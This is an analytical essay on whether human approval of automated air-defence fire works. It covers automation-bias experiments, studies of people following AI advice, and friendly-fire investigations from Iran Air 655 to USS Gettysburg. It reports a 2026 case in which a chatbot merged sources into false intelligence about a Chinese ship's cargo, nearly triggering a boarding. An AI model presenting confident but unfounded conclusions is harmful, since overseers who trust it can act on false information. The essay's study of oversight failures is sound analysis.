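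The operator's screen further weakens human approval as a safeguard. Patriot's software classifies a track and shows the operator a symbol. If the symbol is wrong and the operator simply agrees with it, the approval adds no evidence. A crew connected to air-traffic control can check the symbol against other information, but a Tor crew alone in a vehicle may have only the track and its speed and height.

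Bode and Watts chose cases in which control had failed, so their work can explain how approval fails but not how often. They published with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, and support a treaty. Their diagnosis also creates a problem for their remedy, because if operators cannot meet the three conditions against a fast missile, a ship bound by a law that requires all three would have to break the law or go undefended.

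War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws the opposite lesson from ship self-defence. It argues that in some settings a system works less well with a person in the loop, and that the appearance of human control can distract from better safeguards. The two sides agree about what the operator can do but disagree about whether to slow the weapon down or stop relying on the operator.

### Experiments on faulty advice

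Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The best-known test of both is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator for a little over an hour. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and press the right button at each of 100 events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters said the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice at six others.

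Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the average results. The unaided students' score for the wrong-advice events follows by subtraction.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with correct advice | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no warning from the aid | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with wrong advice | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

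The aid helped overall, but a student who always followed it would have scored 88 out of 100, so human judgement added less than one correct response in 100. The students responded correctly in 5.6 of the 12 cases where the aid failed, but wrongly in five of the 88 where it succeeded. If they had handled the 12 failures as well as the unaided group did, they would have scored nearly 95.

The students seem to have followed the aid's wrong advice more because they had stopped looking at the gauges than because they believed the aid over them. They guessed that its advice was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was about 94%, so too much trust cannot fully explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

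The students stopped about 35% of the wrong actions and failed to act on nearly 6% of correct prompts. With the costs used above, a review that performed this badly would do more harm than good even if it took no time. The comparison is rough, because a student busy with a joystick may miss a prompt that a missile crew would notice, but 35% is far below 90%.

A second experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, and found that the pairs did no better. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six pieces of bad advice, so they caught about 46%. Two people who each caught 46% independently would together catch about 71%. The second person also had to solve arithmetic problems while watching the instruments, which may have hidden some benefit of pairing, but a real second officer has other work too. The result gives reason to doubt the two-person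 rule that Hawaii adopted after its false missile alert.

### Rare targets and repeated false alarms

In the students' simulator, the aid failed in 12 out of 100 events. A good protective system fails much less often, which makes each failure harder to notice.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Searchers who seldom find anything decide more quickly that nothing is there.

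Experts show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed about 12%.

A reviewer may dismiss a rare real threat when almost every alarm is false, or approve a rare mistake when the machine is almost always right. Engineers who make the software more accurate therefore cannot assume that the reviewer will keep catching the same share of its errors. If the machine makes a tenth as many mistakes but the reviewer catches 50% of them instead of 90%, the number that get through falls only by half.

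Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore the system. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students answered alarms in roughly the proportion that were real, so those who heard mostly false alarms answered few. A crew that answered a random quarter of its alarms would ignore three-quarters of the real threats.

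Field evidence is less discouraging. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 automatic warnings of aircraft flying too close together at American air-traffic control centres, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored real ones or reacted to them more slowly. The controllers had often already seen the conflict and begun to fix it. Unlike a crew that waits for a console to alert it, they were handling the traffic themselves, so they could judge for themselves which warnings mattered.

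### Experiments with AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security setting, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and measured when people changed their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

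This could mean that a short introductory course on AI makes an operator worse at checking it. The experiment cannot establish that, because Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign knowledge of AI, and people who choose to learn about AI differ in other ways. It also tested a single judgement at a computer, with no lives at stake and no long watch beforehand.

Experiments with doctors come closer to professional work. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with help from a chatbot. One group received correct suggestions throughout, and the other received deliberate errors in three cases. Average scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Part of the gap comes from the good advice that the second group missed, rather than from the errors misleading them, but the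 training plainly did not make the physicians immune to bad advice.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly and very experienced readers about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

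### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which CNN published on 18 September, citing four people familiar with it.

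*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's story about an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, which one source said "almost started a war." Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials re-examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

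CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). All of this rests on anonymous sources.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses the ship case to argue that having a human in the loop does not make military AI safe. He argues that the people in the loop passed the mistake on, when the hope is that they will doubt their screens, as the officer Stanislav Petrov did. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told him that bad analysts have always hidden the uncertainty in their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

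Keating also cites reports that Israeli personnel acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that proposed people in Gaza as targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. In Iran, an American targeting system helped commanders to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. This pace leaves little time to re-examine each file, even if several people share the reviewing.

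The ship case supports Keating's argument only in part, because people also withdrew the report and stopped the operation. Those who read a polished summary in a familiar format missed the problem, which was caught when people went back to the original evidence. The officials also had far more time than a missile crew does. A boarding takes hours to arrange, so the military could have required a check of the original evidence before any aircraft took off.

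### What makes checking work

Defenders of human approval reply that most of these failures come from bad arrangements, which organisations can change. Hawley himself wants crews to learn through experience when to trust the system, to train on hard cases instead of routine drills, and to test designs while engineers can still change them. After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not make training much longer. Hawley reports that crews in tests still made similar errors when events did not follow the script.

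Skitka's second experiment compared the effects of different kinds of instruction. Students told that they *could* verify the aid's advice followed an average of 3.84 of six pieces of bad advice. Those told that they *must* verify it followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, taught about automation bias, the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Explaining the bias raised the share of bad advice that students caught from 36% to 57%. It did not reduce omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no effect on either kind of error.

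Threatening people with blame does not seem to reduce their errors. In simulated flights, making pilots accountable for their decisions produced no significant change in their errors. Pilots who already felt responsible did check more and make fewer errors, but a commander cannot order people to feel responsible.

An experiment with pilots gives some support for showing operators how confident an automated system is. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 flying instructors deal with ice on a simulated aircraft, with advice from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. Pilots who could see how the aid's confidence changed stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall accuracy. A missile crew could likewise be shown that the software rates a track as only 60% likely to be hostile. That number would help only if it was calibrated and the crew had time to act on their doubts.

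Test alarms can compensate for the rarity of real events. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays so that staff see threats more often and learn immediately what they missed. In laboratory work from 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. In Wolfe's first experiment, people missed 30% of targets when targets appeared in 1% of trials, but 7% when they appeared in 50%. A crew's misses would fall by the same amount if test alarms could reproduce that change, but no working crew could spend half its time on fakes.

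Bainbridge pointed out that if supervisors artificially raise the apparent failure rate, operators may stop trusting a system that deserves trust. Crews may also start to assume that any surprising alarm is a test. A supervisor can reduce both problems by revealing each test immediately after the response and by including realistic threats as well as mistakes, so that crews can't score well by approving everything or refusing everything.

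Having information independent of the machine's conclusion probably matters most. The American officers who identified the 1979 warning of a Soviet attack as false telephoned the radar stations, the officials in the ship case re-examined the original intelligence, and the air-traffic controllers had been watching the aircraft before the warning sounded. None of these cases was a controlled experiment, so nobody can quantify the benefit.

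All these remedies except training and test alarms take time during the event. They could make approval much better for a boarding, a slow drone or a suspicious rocket launch, but they can do little for an operator with two seconds left.

### From students to trained crews

Most of the numbers come from students or online volunteers, who faced no consequences for their mistakes. Trained crews know their equipment and have much stronger reasons to be careful, so their error rates may be lower. Other differences could raise those rates. Crews watch for hours rather than a single session, and their machines fail far less often than Skitka's aid did, so they have less practice at catching failures. Fear and fatigue are also unlikely to improve their checking.

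The experiments are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does. The radiologists missed rare targets and followed bad advice just as the volunteers did, so missile crews are probably prone to the same errors. But Skitka's 35% cannot be applied to a Patriot battery. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Cadets are closer to officers than online volunteers are, but they have not spent months on watch with a system that is almost always right.

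A field trial could supply the missing figures. An army would randomly assign batteries to authorisation, supervision, or authorisation with a separate feed of air-traffic data. At unpredictable times during ordinary watches, it would insert simulated tracks, some of them hostile and others friendly aircraft that the software had labelled hostile. The army would have to physically disconnect the launchers, cover the area with another battery and inform headquarters, because a training scenario in a live computer caused the false alarm of 1979.

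The trial would record how many mistaken engagements each crew stopped, how many real threats it dismissed, and how many it lost through delay. These three quantities determine when a human check is worthwhile. Each group would need about 200 mislabelled tracks to distinguish a 90% catch rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence, and more if the errors were concentrated in a few weak crews. Twenty batteries per group, each receiving one such track a week, would reach 200 in ten weeks. Some batteries should receive them much less often, to show how quickly the catch rate falls as mistakes become rare.

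## Who makes the mistake when air defences hit the wrong aircraft?

No armed force appears to have published a trial of that kind, so the best evidence about real crews comes from investigations of shootdowns. Investigators can often work out where the error began by recovering what the radar measured, how the software labelled it and what people told one another. In most of the well-documented cases, a person decided to fire, often based on wrong information from the equipment or a colleague.

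### A climbing airliner reported as descending

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people aboard. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that military jets also used. Commanders had recently warned the cruiser's crew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to that airfield.

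The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and the missiles hit it about seven minutes later. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

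The crew first misidentified the aircraft. The IFF operator's set received replies from one stretch of range, called a range gate, which the operator had to move to follow a target. The operator left the gate near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. At some point the set showed a military code that Iranian F-14s had used, and investigators thought it could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large screens. The Aegis computer, which matches IFF replies to tracks, had recorded only the ordinary code that the control tower had given the airliner.

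The crew then got the airliner's altitude wrong. When it was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began telling the command team that it was descending and speeding up, and several others later remembered seeing or hearing the same. The ship's data tapes show that the airliner climbed continuously, passing 12,000 feet at about that time and reaching 13,500 feet when the first missile hit. It was flying at about 380 knots, though some of the crew remembered 445.

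Rogers turned the firing key himself. The regional commander had agreed to the shot on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. The ship broadcast repeated warnings on a military frequency and the civilian distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and two sets of controllers. He also thought the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

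Investigators could not fully explain the false report of a descent. Two Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the range, which was falling, instead of the altitude.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The airliner was at first track 4474, but the computer then adopted the number 4131 from another ship and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got correct information about the jet. The tapes partly support this, because they show track 4474 at 110 miles and 448 knots two minutes before the missiles hit, which is close to the speed wrongly reported for the airliner. But Fogarty's report does not offer this explanation, and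 a single mistaken answer would not explain why a petty officer kept reporting a descent mile after mile.

Whatever the cause, a colleague could have caught the error. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the aircraft's altitude on a readout in front of him and did not look at it. He had time to look, since a glance takes two seconds and an airliner at 380 knots covers only about a fifth of a mile in that time. The large screens that Rogers was watching could not show altitude as it changed. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, recommended that they show at least whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

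The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and also had the aircraft on radar. Its captain saw that the aircraft was climbing and judged it to be a civilian airliner, but according to the Navy's history he assumed that the Vincennes's crew had better information and did not pass his view on.

Supporters of automation often cite this case, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and an operator had labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after take-off. A system preset to fire at any approaching aircraft with that label might also have shot it down, and sooner, because Rogers held fire past the 20-mile point at which he had said he would engage.

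The reviewers also disagreed about blame. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed it on unchecked. Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone had been decisive, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice. Fogarty found no culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy.

### Friendly jets that looked like missiles

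The crew of the USS Vincennes got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though the ship's computer had it right. In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot's software misidentified friendly aircraft, and the crews accepted the error.

Late on 22 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the screen showed one heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew believed they were about to be hit. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and fired when the jet was 25 kilometres away.

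The software was working as its designers intended. They had based its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use around the world, and the criteria were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

IFF could have corrected the mistake, but it failed on both sides. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted challenge, probably because of a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The battery could not use the simpler, unencrypted mode because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the jet's whole IFF set.

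The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Like other Patriot crews, they had learned to trust the system, react quickly and engage early. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. In that case, a pause would have helped even if the crew had done nothing during it.

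American and British investigators explained the Tornado's loss differently. US Central Command (CENTCOM) traced the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed* reported in 2004. The British board listed eight contributory factors, only one of which was the Tornado's IFF. The others included the rules of engagement, the Patriot crew's training and a return route that took no account of where the Patriots were.

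On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. If both batteries ran the same software with the same criteria, their agreement was not independent confirmation. The official summary did not explain why the batteries were wrong or specify which procedures the soldiers broke. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the findings took more than 20 months to appear.

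In the remaining incident, the Patriot did not fire. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed the battery's radar. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* identifies the fighter as an F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site, so both the equipment and the pilot raised false alarms in this incident.

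The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". Crews ran the system largely on automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

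Sorties far outnumbered missiles, so if the software had mistaken only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms against nine real missiles. The board judged the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, but wanted operators to have more control over the battery's actions.

### A launcher that had lost its bearings

A crew with accurate equipment can still get a false picture if they set it up wrongly. On 8 January 2020, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defence crews expected retaliation.

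Iran's civil aviation investigators traced the error to a Tor missile launcher, which carries its own radar. The crew had moved the vehicle during the night and not properly realigned it with north, so every bearing on the screen was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The radar correctly detected an aircraft, which was southeast of the launcher and climbing away from the airport, but on the screen it seemed to be approaching from the southwest.

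The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The unit's procedures barred an operator who could not reach the centre from firing. This operator took the airliner for a threat and fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting it, and launched another missile about half a minute later. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had only ten seconds to decide.

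According to the Iranian investigators, the airliner was shot down only because four things all went wrong: the alignment, the message, the identification and the decision to fire without permission. The rule requiring permission was a sound safeguard, but nothing in the launcher enforced it. A designer could have made the launcher unable to fire without a signal from headquarters, but an attacker could then have disabled it by cutting the link.

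Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so its account deserves some caution. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it criticised Iran's explanation and held Iran's civil and military leaders responsible as well as the launcher's crew. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the crew's commander to ten years in prison and nine other people to much shorter terms.

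### A cruiser fires at its own carrier's jets

USS Gettysburg had more people, better sensors and more sources of information than the Tor crew. But on the night of 21–22 December 2024, it fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

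The cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing at the carrier's escorts. A jet coming in to land looks somewhat like one because it flies low towards a ship. The two launches came about a minute apart.

The crew should have had several ways to recognise the jets, but most were failing. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had failed repeatedly, and the people on watch did not know it was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had limited its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and had labelled the two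 jets "unknown".

A hidden IFF fault is dangerous because silence suggests an aircraft is hostile only if a friendly one would have answered. Suppose a working system gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and from no hostile ones. Silence then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 50. If the system fails half the time, silence only about doubles those odds. A crew unaware of the fault will still treat silence as strong evidence, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

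The captain decided to fire. Investigators called the decision "neither responsible nor prudent", and found that it was wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved him in January 2025.

People outside the ship made mistakes too. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer responsible gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The order came too late to affect the second missile, and the delay left any other jet in the air at risk. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

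The three causes given in the Navy's public summary, which Janes quotes, all concern people: too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem had affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis. Better teamwork might well have saved the jet, and so might an IFF system that alerted its operators when it stopped working.

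### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Many readers took "air defenses" to mean missiles fired from the ground.

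People familiar with the episode told Air & Space Forces Magazine on 3 March that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The next day the reporter Lara Seligman, citing three people who knew of the initial reports, wrote that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. TWZ could not independently confirm this (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, 2026).

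A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested that small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind had hit the F-15Es. The pilot found the incident "perplexing", because allied pilots learn to check IFF first and then identify the aircraft by eye. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

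No final findings appear to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which covers losses reported as late as September, still relies on CENTCOM's statement from March. If the unnamed sources are right, a pilot misidentified three aircraft and an automatic system played little or no part. The case is too uncertain to count as pilot error, and there is no good reason to count it as a machine failure.

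Aircrews have continued to target friendly aircraft by mistake since. A US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It is unclear whether anything hit the jet, and the full investigation is still under way.

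### Where the errors began

The table sorts the established errors by origin. A dash means that no public finding has established an error of that kind.

| Case | Sensor | Software | Set-up | Communication | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | — | Main screens did not show altitude | IFF gate left at the airfield | False descent reported to the captain | Adviser did not check; captain fired |
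| Tornado, 2003 | Jet's IFF did not reply | Missile criteria too broad | One set of IFF codes not loaded | No direct link to headquarters | Crew trusted the label and fired |
| F/A-18, 2003 | — | Jet classified as a missile | — | — | Soldiers broke launch procedures |
| F-16, 2003 | — | Battery tracked a friendly jet | — | Pilot did not know the battery was friendly | Pilot attacked the radar |
| Flight 752, 2020 | — | — | Launcher misaligned | Report did not reach command | Operator fired without permission |
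| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Radar coverage reduced | IFF software fault | — | Link 16 outages; late order to cease fire | Captain fired at unidentified jets |
| F-15Es, 2026 | — | — | — | — | Pilot error suspected but not confirmed |

The judgement column has the most entries, but this is weak evidence that people are the main problem. Somebody could have prevented each of these attacks, so an investigator can always find a decision that would have changed the outcome. The programmer who chose the missile criteria years earlier is harder to notice, as is the official who did not fix the IFF after it failed in exercises.

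The cases count against a rule of always trusting or always distrusting the computer. A crew that always trusted it would probably have spared Flight 655, because the computer had the right altitude, but would still have shot down the Tornado. Constant distrust might have saved the Tornado, but it would also have made the crew hesitate over the nine real missiles.

More time would have helped in some of these cases but not all. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the battery had waited, because the jet was about to change course. With a delay, the operator who fired at Flight 752 could have kept trying to reach headquarters. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was already available, and the team needed someone to look at it. The Gettysburg's crew might have used another minute to ask the carrier which jets were still in the air, but only if they had suspected that their own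 picture of the airspace was wrong.

Human authorisation did not prevent these shootdowns. In at least four of them, including both involving American cruisers, a person decided to fire. These cases do not show that authorisation is useless.

### Why accidents cannot give an error rate

A list of accidents contains only the mistakes that nobody stopped, so it cannot show how often crews catch a system's mistakes. Suppose a missile system wrongly recommends firing at 100 friendly aircraft and its crews refuse 98 times. The public learns of two shootdowns, both approved by people. The public would learn the same thing if the system made only two wrong recommendations and the crews approved both, even though the crews caught 98% of the mistakes in the first case and none in the second.

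The public seldom learns when a crew decides not to fire. The judgement on USS Sides that the aircraft was an airliner became public only because another ship shot it down, and the Gettysburg's targeting of a third jet became public only because the ship had shot down the first. If the Gettysburg had targeted all three jets and fired at none, the Navy would probably have published nothing.

The number of chances to make a mistake matters just as much. Patriot systems shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the error rate varies greatly depending on what that number is divided by.

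| Divided by | Number | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Targets known to have been shot at (nine missiles, two aircraft) | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Sorties × batteries, if every battery saw every sortie | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |

The first figure is useful to a commander who wants to know how often a Patriot shot was a mistake, and the second to a pilot who wants to know the risk of one flight. An engineer who wants to know how often the system wrongly fires at a friendly aircraft it can see needs something like the third. But the actual number of observations was certainly lower than 2.46 million, because many flights never came within range of most batteries. The Defense Science Board said only that the number was in the millions.

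Two accidents are also too few to estimate the risk precisely. Two could occur by chance if the true average for a war like that one were anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. The risk per sortie could therefore have been as low as one in 170,000 or as high as one in 5,700, even if every sortie had carried the same risk, which was not the case.

None of these rates shows whether people or software made more of the mistakes, because each rate covers both. They are also comparable with another system's rate only if that system faced a similar mix of friends and enemies. A Patriot battery with the same faulty criteria could have a perfect record if it faced only enemy missiles.

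Even a count of refusals to fire can mislead. A CENTCOM spokesperson told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that crews had not fired at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were going to land. Those were correct decisions to save interceptors, but they don't show how well a crew can recognise a friendly aircraft.

### Which records would settle the question

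To measure the error rate, an armed force would have to log every track that its system classified as hostile, including those nobody fired at. Each entry would have to include the software's recommendation, the system's mode, the crew's decision and how long they took to make it. Analysts would later add what the object really was, using flight plans, transponder records and wreckage.

That would give counts of hostile objects engaged, hostile objects missed, harmless objects engaged and harmless objects spared. If analysts kept the software's recommendation separate from the crew's decision, they could use these counts and the crews' response times to estimate r, m and d in the formula for when a check is worthwhile.

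Much of the equipment for this already exists. In 1988 analysts used the Vincennes's tapes to reconstruct the aircraft's path second by second and to identify which buttons most of the console operators had pressed. They could not recover what Rogers and his two closest advisers had done at their own consoles, but a designer could add that recording. A navy could run the same analysis on tapes from uneventful watches.

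If the software wrongly recommended firing at one harmless aircraft in 10,000, analysts would need tapes of two million harmless tracks to find 200 such cases, the number each group in the field trial would need. About 1,775 commercial flights a week passed through one Gulf control centre at the time of the Vincennes shootdown, so a single ship that tracked them all would take about 22 years to record two million. Twenty ships in different but equally busy places would take a little over a year.

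Some tracks would remain uncertain. If an unidentified aircraft turns away after a warning, nobody may ever learn whether its pilot meant to attack. Analysts would have to report those cases separately, because counting them all as harmless would make the crew look too quick to suspect an attack, and counting them all as hostile would hide false alarms.

Armed forces may already hold some of these figures, particularly from exercises, but they publish very little. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions of the Gettysburg investigation. Armed forces have good reasons to keep a weapon's exact criteria secret, but hiding a yearly total of wrong recommendations and refusals is harder to justify, because an enemy could do little with it and outsiders need it to judge either the crews or the software.

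## What happens when defences are switched off, blind or slow?

Wrongful shootdowns are an argument for more human control, while attacks that got through are the usual argument for less, because an automatic system might have fired while people hesitated. A defence can miss a real threat because the crew left the automatic function off, the sensors or software failed to detect the threat, or people misread a detection or took too long to act on it. Automatic fire can't stop a threat the equipment never detected, so whether a miss supports less human control depends on its cause.

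### USS Stark's gun on standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship had a Phalanx gun, designed to stop such missiles, but did not fire it.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's 1987 investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with heavy redactions, reconstructs the evening almost minute by minute.

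| Local time | The Mirage | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | Flying south over the Gulf | The Phalanx operator goes to the toilet without telling the officer in charge |
| 20:58 | Appears on the ship's radar | The captain has just gone to his cabin |
| 21:03 | 43 nautical miles away | A radar operator asks to warn the pilot by radio; the officer in charge says "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices |
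| 21:07 | Fires the first missile | A lookout reports a bright light; the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | The ship radios two warnings, and a sailor arms the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | The alarm for battle stations sounds |

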